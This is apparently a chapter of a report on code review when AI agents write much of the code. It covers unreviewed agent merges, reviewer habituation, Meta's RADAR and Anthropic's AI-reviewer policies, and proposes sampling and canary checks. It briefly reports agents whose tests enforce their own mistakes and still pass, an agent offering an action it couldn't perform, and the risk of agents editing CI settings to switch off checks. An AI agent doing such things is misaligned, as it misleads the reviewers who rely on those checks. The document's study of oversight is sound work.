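| Management encourages or rewards reviewing | 27% | 16% |
| Changes must be ready before anyone requests a review | 41% | 15% |
| The team blocks very large or complex changes | 18% | 11% |
| The company assigns more people or hours to review | 31% | 11% |
| Developers get training or share knowledge and tools | 12% | 10% |
| Meetings or messages promote a better review culture | 22% | 3% |

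In a separate ranking of ways to use AI, having authors run an AI review before submitting code came first, ahead of using several AI reviewers or running several passes. When asked how they manage their attention, developers rated focusing on selected parts of a change and setting aside more time about equally.

These are opinions about what helps, not measured effects. Reviewers will like a remedy that moves work to authors, even if it doesn't reduce the total work or the number of bugs that reach customers. Popularity also depends partly on familiarity. Training ranks low, but only 12% had used or seen it and 10% put it in their top two, so it may deserve a higher rank. A company could test self-review by requiring it on half its teams and comparing the hours spent and production incidents in the two halves.

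### How many agent changes merge unreviewed

In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) collected pull requests from 2,860 public GitHub repositories through February 2026. In mid-2025, these projects merged over 50% of agent pull requests without human review. By February 2026, that share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the share for people's pull requests, which had stayed at about 14%.

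Big projects dominate these totals. In the typical project, the unreviewed share was near zero in every month, so the fall probably reflects a minority of projects that stopped merging agents' work without review. In May 2025, 34% of the repositories with agent pull requests merged all of them unreviewed, compared with 13% in February 2026.

By contrast, at the company He and colleagues studied, which had a doubling target, the share of pull requests that no person reviewed rose to 32%. The public projects had no such target, and their maintainers may have become more cautious after seeing what agents submitted.

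In projects that skip some reviews, 69% of agents' test changes merged unreviewed, compared with 41% of their restructuring and 25% of their bug fixes. For people's pull requests, the figures ranged only from 8% to 14%. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that projects choose what to review by perceived risk. Tests look safe because they don't change what customers see, but an agent's test can repeat a mistake in the agent's code and still pass, which misleads anyone who later relies on the result.

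Some changes may also miss the automatic checks. Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026) found in *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* that peripheral developers, who are less involved in a project, were more likely than core developers to merge agents' changes without running CI.

The 12% figure also counts a change as reviewed if only its author looked at it. Agarwal and colleagues measured author-only review separately, averaging across projects and over the whole period. Their share of changes with no human review is higher than in the latest figures because their average includes the early months and weights small and large projects equally.

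| People who took part in the review | Agent pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One person other than the author | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Someone besides the author took part in about 25% of agents' pull requests and 48% of people's. But if we count the agent as the author, the developer who gave it the task becomes an independent reviewer. By that count, about 66% of agents' pull requests get independent review, a higher share than people's.

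The right figure for a team that holds a person responsible for an agent's code is 25%. A developer who reads her agent's code provides a real check. But she chose the task and wrote the instructions, so if she misunderstood how discount codes expire, for example, she will probably approve code that contains the same mistake.

### Merge rates for different agents

The share of pull requests that projects accept varies a lot between agents. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* gives these figures for pull requests in popular GitHub projects, from data collected in 2025. The time runs from opening a pull request to merging or closing it.

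| Agent | Merged | Median time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 82.6% | Under 1 hour |
| Devin | 53.8% | 9 hours |
| GitHub Copilot | 43.0% | 13 hours |

The way people use an agent can also produce these differences, so they aren't a reliable ranking of the agents' code. If a developer sees an agent's work before she opens a pull request, she can discard the failures and they aren't counted, whereas every failure counts if the agent opens the pull request as soon as it starts. Developers may also give different agents different tasks. All these agents have changed since then, so the figures are little help in choosing one now.

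We also can't infer much about the review from a decision made within an hour. Receiving at least one review was the strongest predictor of merging in the study, but reviewers probably spend their time on changes that already look promising. The researchers read 60 pull requests closely. In 32 of them, a reviewer gave specific feedback and the agent acted on it, and 30 of those merged. All ten with a disagreement about design failed. Reviewers and agents can apparently settle details in comments, but an agent rarely rescues a change when the reviewer rejects its basic approach.

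### How closely reviewers look

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) reports 11.8% more rounds of discussion on agents' code, but this doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers checked it more closely. The increase is from roughly 1.8 comments per conversation to 2.0, and some of it comes from agents replying to reviewers. In one exchange of 16 turns, an agent offered to open a separate pull request, and the reviewer then had to find out that it couldn't.

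Questions meant to understand a change made up 31% of reviewers' opening comments on people's code but only 17% on agents' code. On agents' code, reviewers much more often said what to change without asking a question or pointing out a weakness (32.6% of comments, against 11.7% on people's code). Reviewers may think it pointless to ask an agent for its reasons, but they also used those questions to learn why the code was there.

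Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for signs that reviewers relax as they get used to agents. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests in 2025 and compared the first tenth of each person's reviews with the last tenth.

| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
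| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The agents' pull requests didn't get smaller over this period, and approval rates for people's pull requests in the same projects fell. Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload explains this best. They argue that reviewers who had rationally come to trust the agents would approve more often but still inspect the code just as deeply.

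The number of comments doesn't measure how carefully a reviewer looked, which weakens the argument. If the agents improved during 2025, which the researchers couldn't rule out, an equally careful reviewer would have less to comment on. People also tend to write fewer comments when they approve a change, so the rise in approvals and the fall in comments are partly the same finding. A team could test for habituation more directly by occasionally planting known bugs in practice pull requests and recording whether reviewers catch them less often over time.

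Awan (2026) followed 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after they started working alongside agents, and compared them with 228 developers in repositories without agent activity. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive in both groups, so Awan attributes the decline to wider trends in software development.

This usefully corrects studies that look only at projects with agents. It doesn't rule out AI as a cause, though, because developers in the comparison group may have used AI under their own names, and the wider trend may come from AI. Yu and colleagues' results don't directly contradict Awan's, because Yu and colleagues compared agents' and people's pull requests within the same projects, while Awan compared developers across projects.

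Awan found that pull request descriptions became 76.8% longer after agents arrived and that testing improved a little. The wider trend didn't explain either change. The longer descriptions are consistent with the Microsoft survey, where missing context was one of the few problems that had become less common.

Developers sometimes rely on passing tests instead of reading the code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which developers found unfamiliar agent code hard to review and sometimes took passing tests as evidence that it was correct. It also cites data on Claude Code showing that experienced users turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often. These users still pay attention to the agent's work while approving fewer individual actions.

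### Three meanings of "reviewed"

These studies measure different aspects of review, which may be why they seem to disagree about whether it is getting better or worse. Agarwal and colleagues' 12% figure measures whether any review happened. Comments, approval rates and developers' own accounts are clues to how thorough it was. Participation records show whether a person did the review and whether that person was independent of the code's author.

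Suppose the shop merges 100 agent changes in June and another 100 the following February. People review 48 of them in June and 88 in February, but they still have time to read only 20 carefully, the same number as in June. The share of changes with no review falls from 52% to 12%, which looks like a great improvement, while the share of reviews that are careful falls from 42% to 23%, which looks like habituation.

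Review records are also becoming a less reliable guide to whether a person did the review. In the Microsoft survey, 13% of those asked about their use of AI said they post AI-generated comments by hand without editing them. Anyone counting comments would presumably attribute these to a person.

A comment from an AI reviewer doesn't mean that anyone dealt with the problem. In the projects Zhong and colleagues studied, developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5% of those from people. Between 85% and 87% of the conversations that an AI reviewer started ended with its first comment. Many of the ignored suggestions may have been bad, but the record of an AI review looks the same whether developers ignored a bad suggestion or a real problem.

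*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering leaders. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review and benefits if review looks like a problem, sponsored the survey. Even so, 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it.

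Fewer claimed to understand what they were reviewing. Of the respondents, 58% said they understand the intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. Only 26% were very confident that they understand AI-generated changes as thoroughly as changes written by people. If a team's rules assume that a reviewer understands every line, much of this manual review falls into the audit gap.

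Reviewers could still do well by reading the dangerous parts closely and skimming the rest, but 68% of respondents said that reviewers don't consistently know which changes need more scrutiny. Only 14% said their organization has clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. Few organizations would notice if reviewers chose the wrong parts to skim. Kerner reports that 22% of respondents said their organization tracks the defects that reach production, while 30% said it tracks how much AI it uses and 24% said it tracks no review metrics.

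### Knowledge that review used to spread

People have traditionally used review to learn about the code as well as to check it. In the Microsoft survey, 62% agreed that their review conversations feel less like mentoring than before, and 19% disagreed. Half said review has become less useful for learning new ways to write code, and 28% disagreed. One interviewee used to teach engineers through his comments and now feels like "just a pass through back to these LLMs".

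An explanation is more useful when its reader remembers it. If a reviewer tells a junior developer that the company counts money in whole cents, she can apply that rule to all her later code. An agent may correct the current change but repeat the mistake in its next task. One interviewee blocked a pull request and received a very similar one a month later. Adding the rule to the agent's instructions prevents this, but it doesn't teach the junior developer why the company uses cents.

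The evidence is mixed on whether teams understand their own code less. In the survey, 43% agreed that review has become less valuable for maintaining their understanding of the code, but 38% disagreed, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. One architect who had built a review agent was reluctant to let it run by itself every day, because reviewing is the main way he learns what is happening in the product.

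Agarwal and colleagues used AI to help sort 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads about code review, and built a theory from the arguments they found. In this theory, a hurried reviewer learns less about the code, which makes her next review harder and shallower, so she learns even less. One practitioner they quote described the move to higher-level concerns by saying, "We are not reviewing the recipe. We are tasting the dish." This move can have a similar effect even when reviewers concentrate, because someone who checks only the design never learns how the details work.

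The researchers present this plausible theory as one for others to test. People who write online about code review may have unusually strong opinions, and some of the posts may be AI-written. The theory also allows for the opposite outcome, in which suspicious reviewers read agents' code closely and get better at finding subtle bugs.

A team can check how many people understand each part of its code without waiting for the research. It could ask each developer which parts they could repair during an outage without an agent's help. If only one person names the payment code, the team should have a second person review changes to it, even when the first could approve them faster alone.

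### Who checks what now

The division of work below is typical of what these studies describe, though teams vary widely.

| What needs checking | Who usually checks it | What often goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the code builds and passes its tests | Machines | The tests repeat the code's mistake |
| Formatting and known faulty patterns | Machines | The project's unwritten rules aren't covered |
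| Ordinary bugs in the changed lines | AI reviewers, with people checking some of their comments | Authors ignore the comments |
| Whether the change solves the right problem | People | The author can't explain what the change is for |
| Whether the design fits the system | People | Reviewers first see the design when the code is finished |
| Payments, permissions and other risky code | People, if they recognize the risk | Nobody has said which changes need a closer look |
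| Every line of a large, ordinary change | Often nobody | A subtle bug merges with an approval |
| Whether an agent's tests check the right behavior | Often nobody | Later reviewers trust the passing result |
| Whether anyone besides the author understands the code | Often nobody | The team finds out during an outage |
| Whether reviews are catching fewer bugs than before | Often nobody | Approvals keep rising, so review appears to be working |

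## Merging low-risk changes without a human reader

A team that can't read every change can decide in advance which ones to leave unread. Otherwise, how closely a change is read depends on how busy its reviewer is. A hurried reviewer may skim a change to the payment code while a colleague spends half an hour on a corrected help page.

Some companies sort changes by risk before anyone opens them. The safest changes merge automatically, some merge at once and get a human reader afterwards, and the rest wait for a person. The online shop might sort its changes like this:

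| What happens | Examples at the shop | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The change merges automatically | Fixing a typo in the help pages, deleting a function that nothing calls | The build would expose most mistakes, and a revert fixes the others |
| The change merges now and a person reads it within days | A new way to sort the staff's list of orders | A mistake would annoy staff but cost little in the meantime |
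| The change waits for a person | The discount calculation, access to invoices, a script that edits stored orders, CI settings | A mistake could cost money, expose data or disable other checks before anyone noticed |

The sorting depends on how likely a change is to be wrong and how much damage it could do before someone undoes it. A change's size doesn't reliably predict the damage. For example, the one-line edit at Anthropic would have broken authentication. Osmani also considers how long the team will keep the code and how many people need to understand it.

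An agent that edits CI settings can switch off the tests that justify merging without a reader. A team could easily overlook this risk because CI settings don't reach customers. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) examined agents' pull requests that changed both an application and the system that deploys it, and between 43.1% and 56.2% merged without human inspection. Even among outside contributors with no special permissions, the odds of a human review were 63.7% lower for agents than for people. If people's changes had an 80% chance of review, agents' would have a 59% chance.

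Sorting changes one at a time can also miss faults that span several of them. In the earlier 900-line example, the parts that together caused the midnight expiry fault might each look fairly safe alone. If small changes merge faster, authors have a reason to split large ones, so a team should handle all linked pull requests the way the riskiest one needs to be handled.

### How Meta scores a change's risk

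Meta started scoring changes for risk because of code freezes, periods such as Black Friday when it holds back changes to avoid outages. According to *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024), a release team originally decided what to freeze, but the company became too large for this. Experts then listed risky parts of the code, and Meta froze every change that touched them. The lists had to be kept up to date, and they also blocked harmless edits, such as a new comment in a risky file.

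The Diff Risk Score, which estimates how likely a change is to cause a serious production incident, replaced the lists. In 2024, Meta calculated it with a logistic regression, a statistical formula that combines weighted facts about the change. The engineers had picked about a dozen of nearly 100 candidate facts, including how many files the change touches, how well its author knows them and whether a critical service uses the code.

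The formula couldn't read the code, so it could still flag a harmless comment. Abreu and colleagues trained language models on past changes and tested both methods on historical data:

| Changes held back, riskiest first | Severe incidents the formula would have prevented | Severe incidents the best language model would have prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.7% | About 26% |
| 10% | 27.9% | About 42% |
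| 50% | 84.6% | About 89% |

Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe the score's current purpose with a stronger example, in which the riskiest 10% of changes include 60% of those that cause incidents. Suppose 20 of every 10,000 changes cause one:

| Group | Changes | Changes that cause an incident | Incident rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 10% | 1,000 | 12 | 1.2% |
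| Other 90% | 9,000 | 8 | 0.089% |

The riskiest group's incident rate is 13.5 times that of the rest. This ratio doesn't depend on the total number of incidents, because (0.6 ÷ 0.1) ÷ (0.4 ÷ 0.9) = 13.5. The 2024 formula's figures give a ratio of about 3.5.

Even with the higher ratio, 988 of the 1,000 riskiest changes are harmless, and 8 of the 20 harmful changes are in the group that looks safer. The score helps a team decide where reviewers should spend their time, but it isn't accurate enough to be the only basis for approving a change.

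Amazon's Prime Video has tested a similar model for letting safe changes through during freezes. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) reports that about 5% of Prime Video's commits have historically caused incidents. On data from 2024, 92.6% of the model's warnings were right, and it caught 78.8% of the risky commits. If 5% of the commits in the test data were also risky, the model would flag about 43 of every 1,000 commits and miss about 11 of the 50 risky ones. About 1.1% of the commits it cleared would then cause incidents, compared with 5% of all commits.

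*A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes an unnamed company where engineers submit tens of thousands of changes a day. It has also moved from freezing all changes during busy seasons to managing the risk of each change. Its engineers call changes "diffs" and merging "landing", as Meta's do, so the company may be Meta.

### The steps in Meta's RADAR

Meta's RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) uses the risk score to decide which changes can merge without a human reader. Adams and colleagues say Meta built it because reviewers were falling behind. Over a year, significant lines per change merged by a person rose by 105.9%, and changes per developer rose by 51%. Together these imply roughly three times as many lines per developer. Meta attributes over 80% of the growth in changes to agents. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups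 had thousands of changes waiting.

RADAR first checks who or what wrote the change, since this determines which of the later checks apply.

| Source of the change | Default risk limit | Does the AI reviewer read it? | Main condition for using RADAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed script, such as one that renames a function everywhere | None | No | People have approved the script |
| A bulk edit that AI writes | Safest 20% | Yes | People have approved the setup |
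| A RACER runbook | Safest 20%, or safest 50% if Meta has put it on an approved list | Yes | A clean 60-day record |
| A person | Safest 5% | Yes | A suitable role and an on-call team |

RACER is Meta's agent for routine maintenance, such as deleting unused code or moving old code to a new framework. Each kind of job has a runbook, a prepared prompt with instructions and limits. At the time of the study, RACER merged about 3,000 changes a week, 59% of them without human revisions.

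The next step is to check whether the runbook is eligible. It must have caused no production incidents in the past 60 days, have low rates of reverts and human rejections, and have merged enough changes for those rates to be reliable. Each runbook also has a daily cap, which ranges from 10 changes up to 2,000 for those with good records. Meta permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents or that work on sensitive code. Two runbooks that make identical edits can get different treatment if one has a history of reverts.

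Fixed rules then exclude changes that always need a human reviewer, including changes to open-source code or to code covered by US financial-reporting law, and changes that need an additional review. For changes written by a person, RADAR also checks the CI results and looks for forbidden phrases and file types.

Changes that pass the fixed rules must also fall within the risk limit, which each part of Meta can set for itself. One part has relaxed its limit for automated changes so much that the risk score effectively excludes none of them, so the AI reviewer mostly decides whether they merge.

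The AI reviewer sorts each edit into safe or risky categories. Safe categories include removing dead code, formatting and adding tests or logging. A suspected bug, a security weakness or a large structural change counts as a risk signal. RADAR accepts the change only if the reviewer finds no risk signal, places every edit in a safe category and reports confidence of at least 8 out of 10. A score of 8 from a language model doesn't necessarily mean an 80% chance of being right, so a team that copies this rule should check how often changes with that score later fail.

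New tests may not be safe to merge unread. The agent's `test_last_day` looked harmless but enforced the wrong rule. Meta reduces this risk somewhat by excluding runbooks with "test" in their names.

RADAR also requires deterministic validation, such as builds and tests that should give the same result every time. An approved automated change then waits for a set period, during which a person can still reject it. The delay helps only if someone looks at the change, which seems unlikely for most changes on a day when RADAR reviews 25,000.

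The process differs slightly for changes written by people. If a change passes the checks, its author can merge it immediately and a colleague reads it later. RADAR then applies stricter criteria, and a change that meets them needs no human review. The author can always wait for a review before merging.

It makes sense for RADAR to be stricter with people than with an agent, because a runbook does one narrow job thousands of times and builds up a record, while a developer's next change could be anything. An agent's fix for expired discount codes is more like the developer's change, and would presumably face the 5% limit if she submitted it under her own name. RADAR's record with routine maintenance is therefore weak evidence for merging agents' new features without a human reading them.

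### Why RADAR's results aren't a fair comparison

Adams and colleagues report that RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. Developers reverted RADAR-reviewed changes at one-third the rate of other changes, and RADAR-reviewed changes caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes.

These results are good evidence that Meta can merge many routine changes this way without a large rise in incidents. They don't show that RADAR reviews code better than people do, because RADAR selects changes that were already unlikely to cause incidents. In Meta's 2024 data, the half of changes that the formula scored as safer caused only 15.4% of severe incidents. The riskier half caused about 5.5 times as many, although human review was standard for both. RADAR's other rules are even more selective, and the 60-day record excludes any runbook that has recently caused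 an incident.

Meta's incident rate for RADAR, a fiftieth of the rate for other changes, may also be too low because Meta divides by all the changes RADAR reviewed, including 203,570 that it didn't merge. If none of those ever merged, dividing by only the merged changes would raise the incident and revert rates by 61%. Incidents would then occur at about a thirty-first of the rate for other changes, and reverts at slightly over half. Some of the 203,570 probably merged after a person approved them, so the true rates are likely between these and Meta's.

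Meta's experts also examined the incidents by hand. In the paper's words, they deemed none "to have been detected by a human reviewer", which probably means that a person would have missed the faults too. But the experts already knew what had gone wrong and were judging their own company's system.

A randomized experiment would be much more convincing. Meta could take changes that qualify for automatic merging, send a random selection to people first, and compare the outcomes. Incidents are rare, so if 1 in 10,000 reviewed changes causes one and merging without a reader doubles the rate, each group would need about 235,000 changes for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A smaller experiment could compare reverts, or count the serious faults that people find before merging.

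A matched comparison would take less work. Changes just inside the 50% limit are much like those just outside it, but only the first group can merge without a reader. If unread changes near the limit cause no more incidents than reviewed ones, selection is a less likely explanation. Meta also loosened one limit from the safest 25% to the safest 50%, so it could compare incidents among changes between those two limits before and after the switch. The paper gives only totals, which could look good even if the newly admitted changes caused more incidents.

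Adams and colleagues also claim that RADAR cuts the median time from publishing a change to closing it by "over 330%". This can't be literally true, because a 100% reduction would bring the time to zero. They may mean that human-reviewed changes take 330% longer, a reduction of about 77%, or 3.3 times as long, a reduction of about 70%. The 35% reduction in review time is possible, but both figures compare different kinds of changes.

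### What Anthropic reads and what it doesn't

Anthropic has a similar problem with volume. It reports merging about 2,500 changes a day into its main repository in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day in September. The September figure may describe the busiest days better than the whole month, because its chart shows about 17,000 a day early in the month and a peak of 30,401 on September 9. If each change took ten minutes to read, 30,000 changes would take 5,000 hours, or an eight-hour day for 625 people.

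Git struggled to handle the load, since CI alone made about 25 million copies of the code a day. Seven people built a replacement called Scion, and Anthropic moved to it in five months. InfoQ's *How Anthropic Redesigned Source Control for AI-Driven Development* (2026) explains that Scion does most of its work on central servers, so developers can no longer work offline. Anthropic also built a review system, Antique, which had almost entirely replaced pull requests in that repository by mid-July.

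The merge counts don't show how many changes a person read. The most detailed account of Anthropic's review rules comes from the Claude Code team, which has its own repository. According to Osmani, Lunt and Wang, a model classifies each pull request there as needing approval from zero, one or two people. The team wants most pull requests to involve at most one person, who can be the author, without an increase in reverts or incidents. It tracks how many human approvals each change gets and how long it waits for people.

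Changes to some code always need a person's approval. In Willison's interview, Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team said that a code owner must approve any change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude Code gives its model. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, paddo (2026) lists billing, the automatic updater and CI files as other examples, and adds that an agent's approval never counts as a person's.

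Claude's review can be the only one for the product's outer layers. Shihipar's colleague Cat Wu said it took more than six months to reach that point. People reviewed everything at first, and the team stopped requiring human review for particular files once AI review was "catching 100% of the issues there".

How reassuring this is depends on how many issues there were. If people had found 30 issues in those files and the AI reviewer had caught all 30, it could still miss up to about 10% of such issues. It could also miss problems that people had overlooked. Still, comparing the AI reviewer with human reviewers for months is a much better basis for removing the humans than a vendor's benchmark score.

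According to paddo, the team keeps a new prompt, tool or model for the reviewer only if it improves the score on tests made from past incidents. This should prevent updates from making the reviewer worse at catching faults it has already been tested on, but the score doesn't measure how well the reviewer will handle a new kind of fault.

From June to September, the Claude Code team's merged pull requests more than doubled, and the share it had to revert fell by more than 40%. At exactly those figures, total reverts would still have risen by 20%. The falling share is encouraging, although better models or easier tasks could also have caused it.

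Paddo thinks the weak point is that every AI reviewer in the process is Claude. He looked at 51 cases in his own projects where another company's model had reviewed a change after Claude. In 29 of them, the other model found a serious bug that Claude then confirmed. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because 12 of the 29 came from one large pull request and some of the bugs were introduced between the two reviews. Still, bugs that all the AI reviewers miss matter more when no person reads the change afterwards.

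### Turning the sorting into rules

*Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic launched the beta of its Claude Ship suite in late November. The suite lets customers set up similar rules with a tool called Approvals. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* explains that a team writes a policy file that matches rules to parts of the repository. Each rule sets how many people must approve a change and whether Claude may approve it. If several rules apply to a change, the strictest one applies. A rule can also depend on the number of changed lines, who opened the pull request, or a model's judgment of the risk.

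Approvals reads the policy from the main branch, so an agent presumably can't loosen the rules for its own pull request. The shop should still require a person to approve any change to the policy file.

A mistake in the settings can let through more changes than the team intended. The author can count as one of the required people, so a rule that requires one person may not bring in anyone else. If a rule requires nobody, a bot's change can merge without any person seeing it. Claude's approval can also satisfy GitHub's own requirement for one approval. A rule that lets Claude approve doesn't start an AI review by itself, so a change could merge with an approval even though neither a person nor a model had reviewed it. The Approvals check doesn't block anything unless the team makes it a required check in GitHub.

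A team can catch many of these mistakes by starting in observe mode, where the tool reports its decisions without enforcing them. Suppose the shop does this for two months while people keep reviewing every change, and the policy would have merged 400 of them automatically. If reviewers found serious faults in six of those 400, the team can see what the six had in common and tighten the rules before any change merges unread.

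### Releasing gradually and undoing mistakes

If nobody reads a change before it merges, the team has to notice faults quickly afterwards and limit how many customers they affect. The Claude Code team usually puts new code behind a flag, a setting that turns it on or off without a new release. Anthropic's employees use the code first, then customers who have chosen to get the latest version, and later those on the stable version. The author and whoever is on call watch for trouble, and can turn off the flag or revert the change.

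Meta also uses canary releases, which give the new version to a small share of users or servers first. The size of that share determines which faults will show up. If the shop takes 20,000 orders a day and a new fault affects 1 order in 1,000, a full release would produce about 20 faulty orders a day, and a canary release would produce proportionally fewer.

| Share of orders using the new version | Orders in a day | Chance of at least one faulty order that day |
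|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 | 18% |
| 5% | 1,000 | 63% |
| 10% | 2,000 | 86% |

An hour at 1% would catch a crash that affects everyone, but it would probably miss this fault. The team also has to monitor the right things. The confirmation email telling customers they had saved five cents would cause no errors, so the shop would notice the mistake only if it tracked something like the average saving reported in its emails.

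High volume makes it harder to find which change to revert. At 30,000 merges a day, about 625 changes merge every half hour. If monitoring takes that long to raise an alarm, any of them could be responsible. A team can find the faulty change by testing the version halfway through the list, then repeating the process on whichever half contains the fault, which takes about ten tests. It can then revert that change if no later changes depend on it.

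A person should review scripts that edit stored data before merging, even if the scripts are short and pass every test, because reverting the code doesn't restore deleted data.

Changes that merge before a person reads them also need a deadline for that reading. Reviewers have less reason to hurry once the code is live, and the longer they wait, the more other developers and agents may build on it. The team could assign each change to a named reader, with three working days to read it. If too many readings are overdue, the team could stop merging changes this way until the readers catch up.

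### Rereading a random sample

Monitoring mostly finds faults that cause visible problems. To estimate how many other faults get merged unnoticed, a team can have people properly review a random sample of automatically merged changes.

Suppose people reread 300 changes and find no faults. If a share p of all automatically merged changes is faulty, the chance of drawing 300 good ones is

(1 − p)^300

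At p = 1%, the chance of a sample with no faults is about 5%, and at higher fault rates it is lower. The team can therefore be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 1%. For fault-free samples of other sizes, dividing 3 by the number of changes gives a close approximation of the upper limit.

This assumes that readers notice every fault, which they won't. Even when told to look for security problems, only about half of the reviewers in Braz and colleagues' study found the logged password. If readers catch half of the faults, the limit doubles.

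| Changes reread with no fault found | Upper limit if readers catch every fault | Upper limit if readers catch half | Reading time at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 9.7% | 10 hours |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 50 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 167 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 500 hours |

The team can estimate how many faults readers miss by mixing changes with known faults in with the real ones. If readers catch the faults in 12 of 20 such changes, the team should divide the limit by about 0.6, although 20 is a small sample too. Assuming readers notice every fault, finding one among the 300 real changes would raise the limit from 1.0% to about 1.6%.

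A limit of 1% may be fine for a small company but not for one like Meta, where 1% of RADAR's 331,720 merged changes would be more than 3,300 faulty ones. Similarly, a runbook that merges 300 changes in 60 days without an incident could still have a true incident rate as high as 1%. Raising its cap to 2,000 changes a day on that evidence alone could lead to 20 incidents a day. The actual rate is probably much lower, but the team should raise the cap gradually and keep checking.

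The team should also sample each source of changes separately. If one runbook produces 2% of the automatic merges, a sample of 300 merges will include about six of its changes, too few to reveal much about it. The team should take larger samples from new runbooks and from changes merged under recently loosened rules.

When a reader finds a serious fault in a sampled change, the team should stop merging that kind of change automatically and search earlier merges for the same mistake. Meta can pause RADAR for a single use case after an incident, and finding such a fault in a sample is an equally good reason to pause.

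## Whether a person must approve every change

Meta and Anthropic let some changes merge without a person reading them. Many developers would object to that, but at least one company has told its people not to review code at all.

### What each side wants

GitHub's *Code review in the age of AI* argues that the developer who presses the merge button is accountable for the code, even if a model wrote part of it. It describes the pull request as a social contract under which "nothing ships until a person is willing to own it". According to the article, the original merge button didn't work until another developer approved the change. Today a team has to turn that requirement on, so a developer can own a change that no one else has looked at.

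In Debian's *General Resolution* (2026), the developers of Debian, a widely used version of the Linux operating system, voted on AI use. Under the winning text, quoted in Slashdot's *Debian Decides*, contributors are expected to understand, review and test AI-assisted work before adding it to Debian, but they don't have to disclose the AI's help. Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* points out that a maintainer can't tell whether a person or a model wrote a change. Debian expects a person to review AI-generated code, but that person can apparently be the contributor.

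In July 2025, StrongDM, a software company, formed a three-person AI team whose members may neither write nor review code, according to McCarthy (2026) in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*. Agents work from specifications and from scenarios that describe what a user should be able to do from start to finish. They revise the software until it handles the scenarios well enough. Mechanical Orchard's *The Software Dark Factory* defends the same approach for replacing old systems, provided a team knows what it wants and how to prove that the new system does it.

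Laycock (2026), chief technology officer of the consultancy Thoughtworks, takes a third view in *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code*. She was responding to Houck, with whom she had disagreed on a panel. Like Houck, she wants to keep the learning and shared ownership that come with review, but she asks why teams wait until the code is finished to get them. She would have developers discuss designs beforehand, work in pairs, leave routine checks to machines, and review code only in exceptional cases.

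Her exceptions include major design changes, sensitive security boundaries, changes that could do widespread damage and anything the team feels unsure about. Houck praises Meta's RADAR for reserving people's attention for the changes where judgment matters most. In practice, both would have people read the risky changes and let machines handle much of the rest. They mainly disagree about whether reviewing code is a good way to learn.

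### Who answers for a change

The simplest argument for requiring a person's approval is that someone has to be answerable when software does harm. The PCI Security Standards Council, which sets security rules for card payments, advises against giving AI any role that requires formally accepting responsibility, because AI can't do that. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* argues that StrongDM's approach reverses how we assign responsibility for software, and that existing regulation isn't prepared for it.

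But a person can answer for a rule without approving each change made under it. At the online shop, the head of engineering could sign a rule that lets corrections to the help pages merge automatically, and answer for those changes. The council similarly allows a responsible person, after a risk analysis, to approve security updates as a group or one system at a time.

Approving a rule instead of each change works when the rule is narrow, because the person who signs off on it can predict roughly what it will let through. If the rule is "merge anything that passes its tests", she is responsible for thousands of changes she can't foresee.

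Compulsory approval has a similar problem when there are too many changes. A developer who must approve 200 changes in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each. If a fault gets through, the company will know whom to blame, but she will have had little chance of preventing it. Holding her responsible is fair only if she has enough time to read the changes and the authority to refuse them.

### Approvals without reading

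Laycock describes inspecting every change as a ceremony that teams have used to create confidence. If the reviewer approves changes without reading them, that confidence is false, and developers may check their own work less carefully because they expect the reviewer to catch their mistakes.

Defenders of compulsory approval can reply that even a rushed review catches some faults. Whether it helps overall depends on how much less carefully the author checks the code when a reviewer will also see it. Suppose an agent's changes contain 100 serious faults, an author working alone catches 60, and a rushed reviewer catches 10% of whatever the author misses.

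| | Author catches | Reviewer catches | Faults that merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Rushed reviewer, author equally careful | 60 | 4 | 36 |
| Rushed reviewer, author less careful | 50 | 5 | 45 |

In this example, the rushed review does harm if the author's own share falls below about 56%. Real authors may relax more or less than that, so a team would have to measure how much its own authors relax.

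Careful review is better, but a team without enough careful reviewers can at least be open about which changes it hasn't carefully reviewed. It could let reviewers mark a change as "approved without reading", or send it through the rules for automatic merging. Someone is still answerable for the change, and people won't later assume that a reviewer inspected it.

### Checking behavior instead of code

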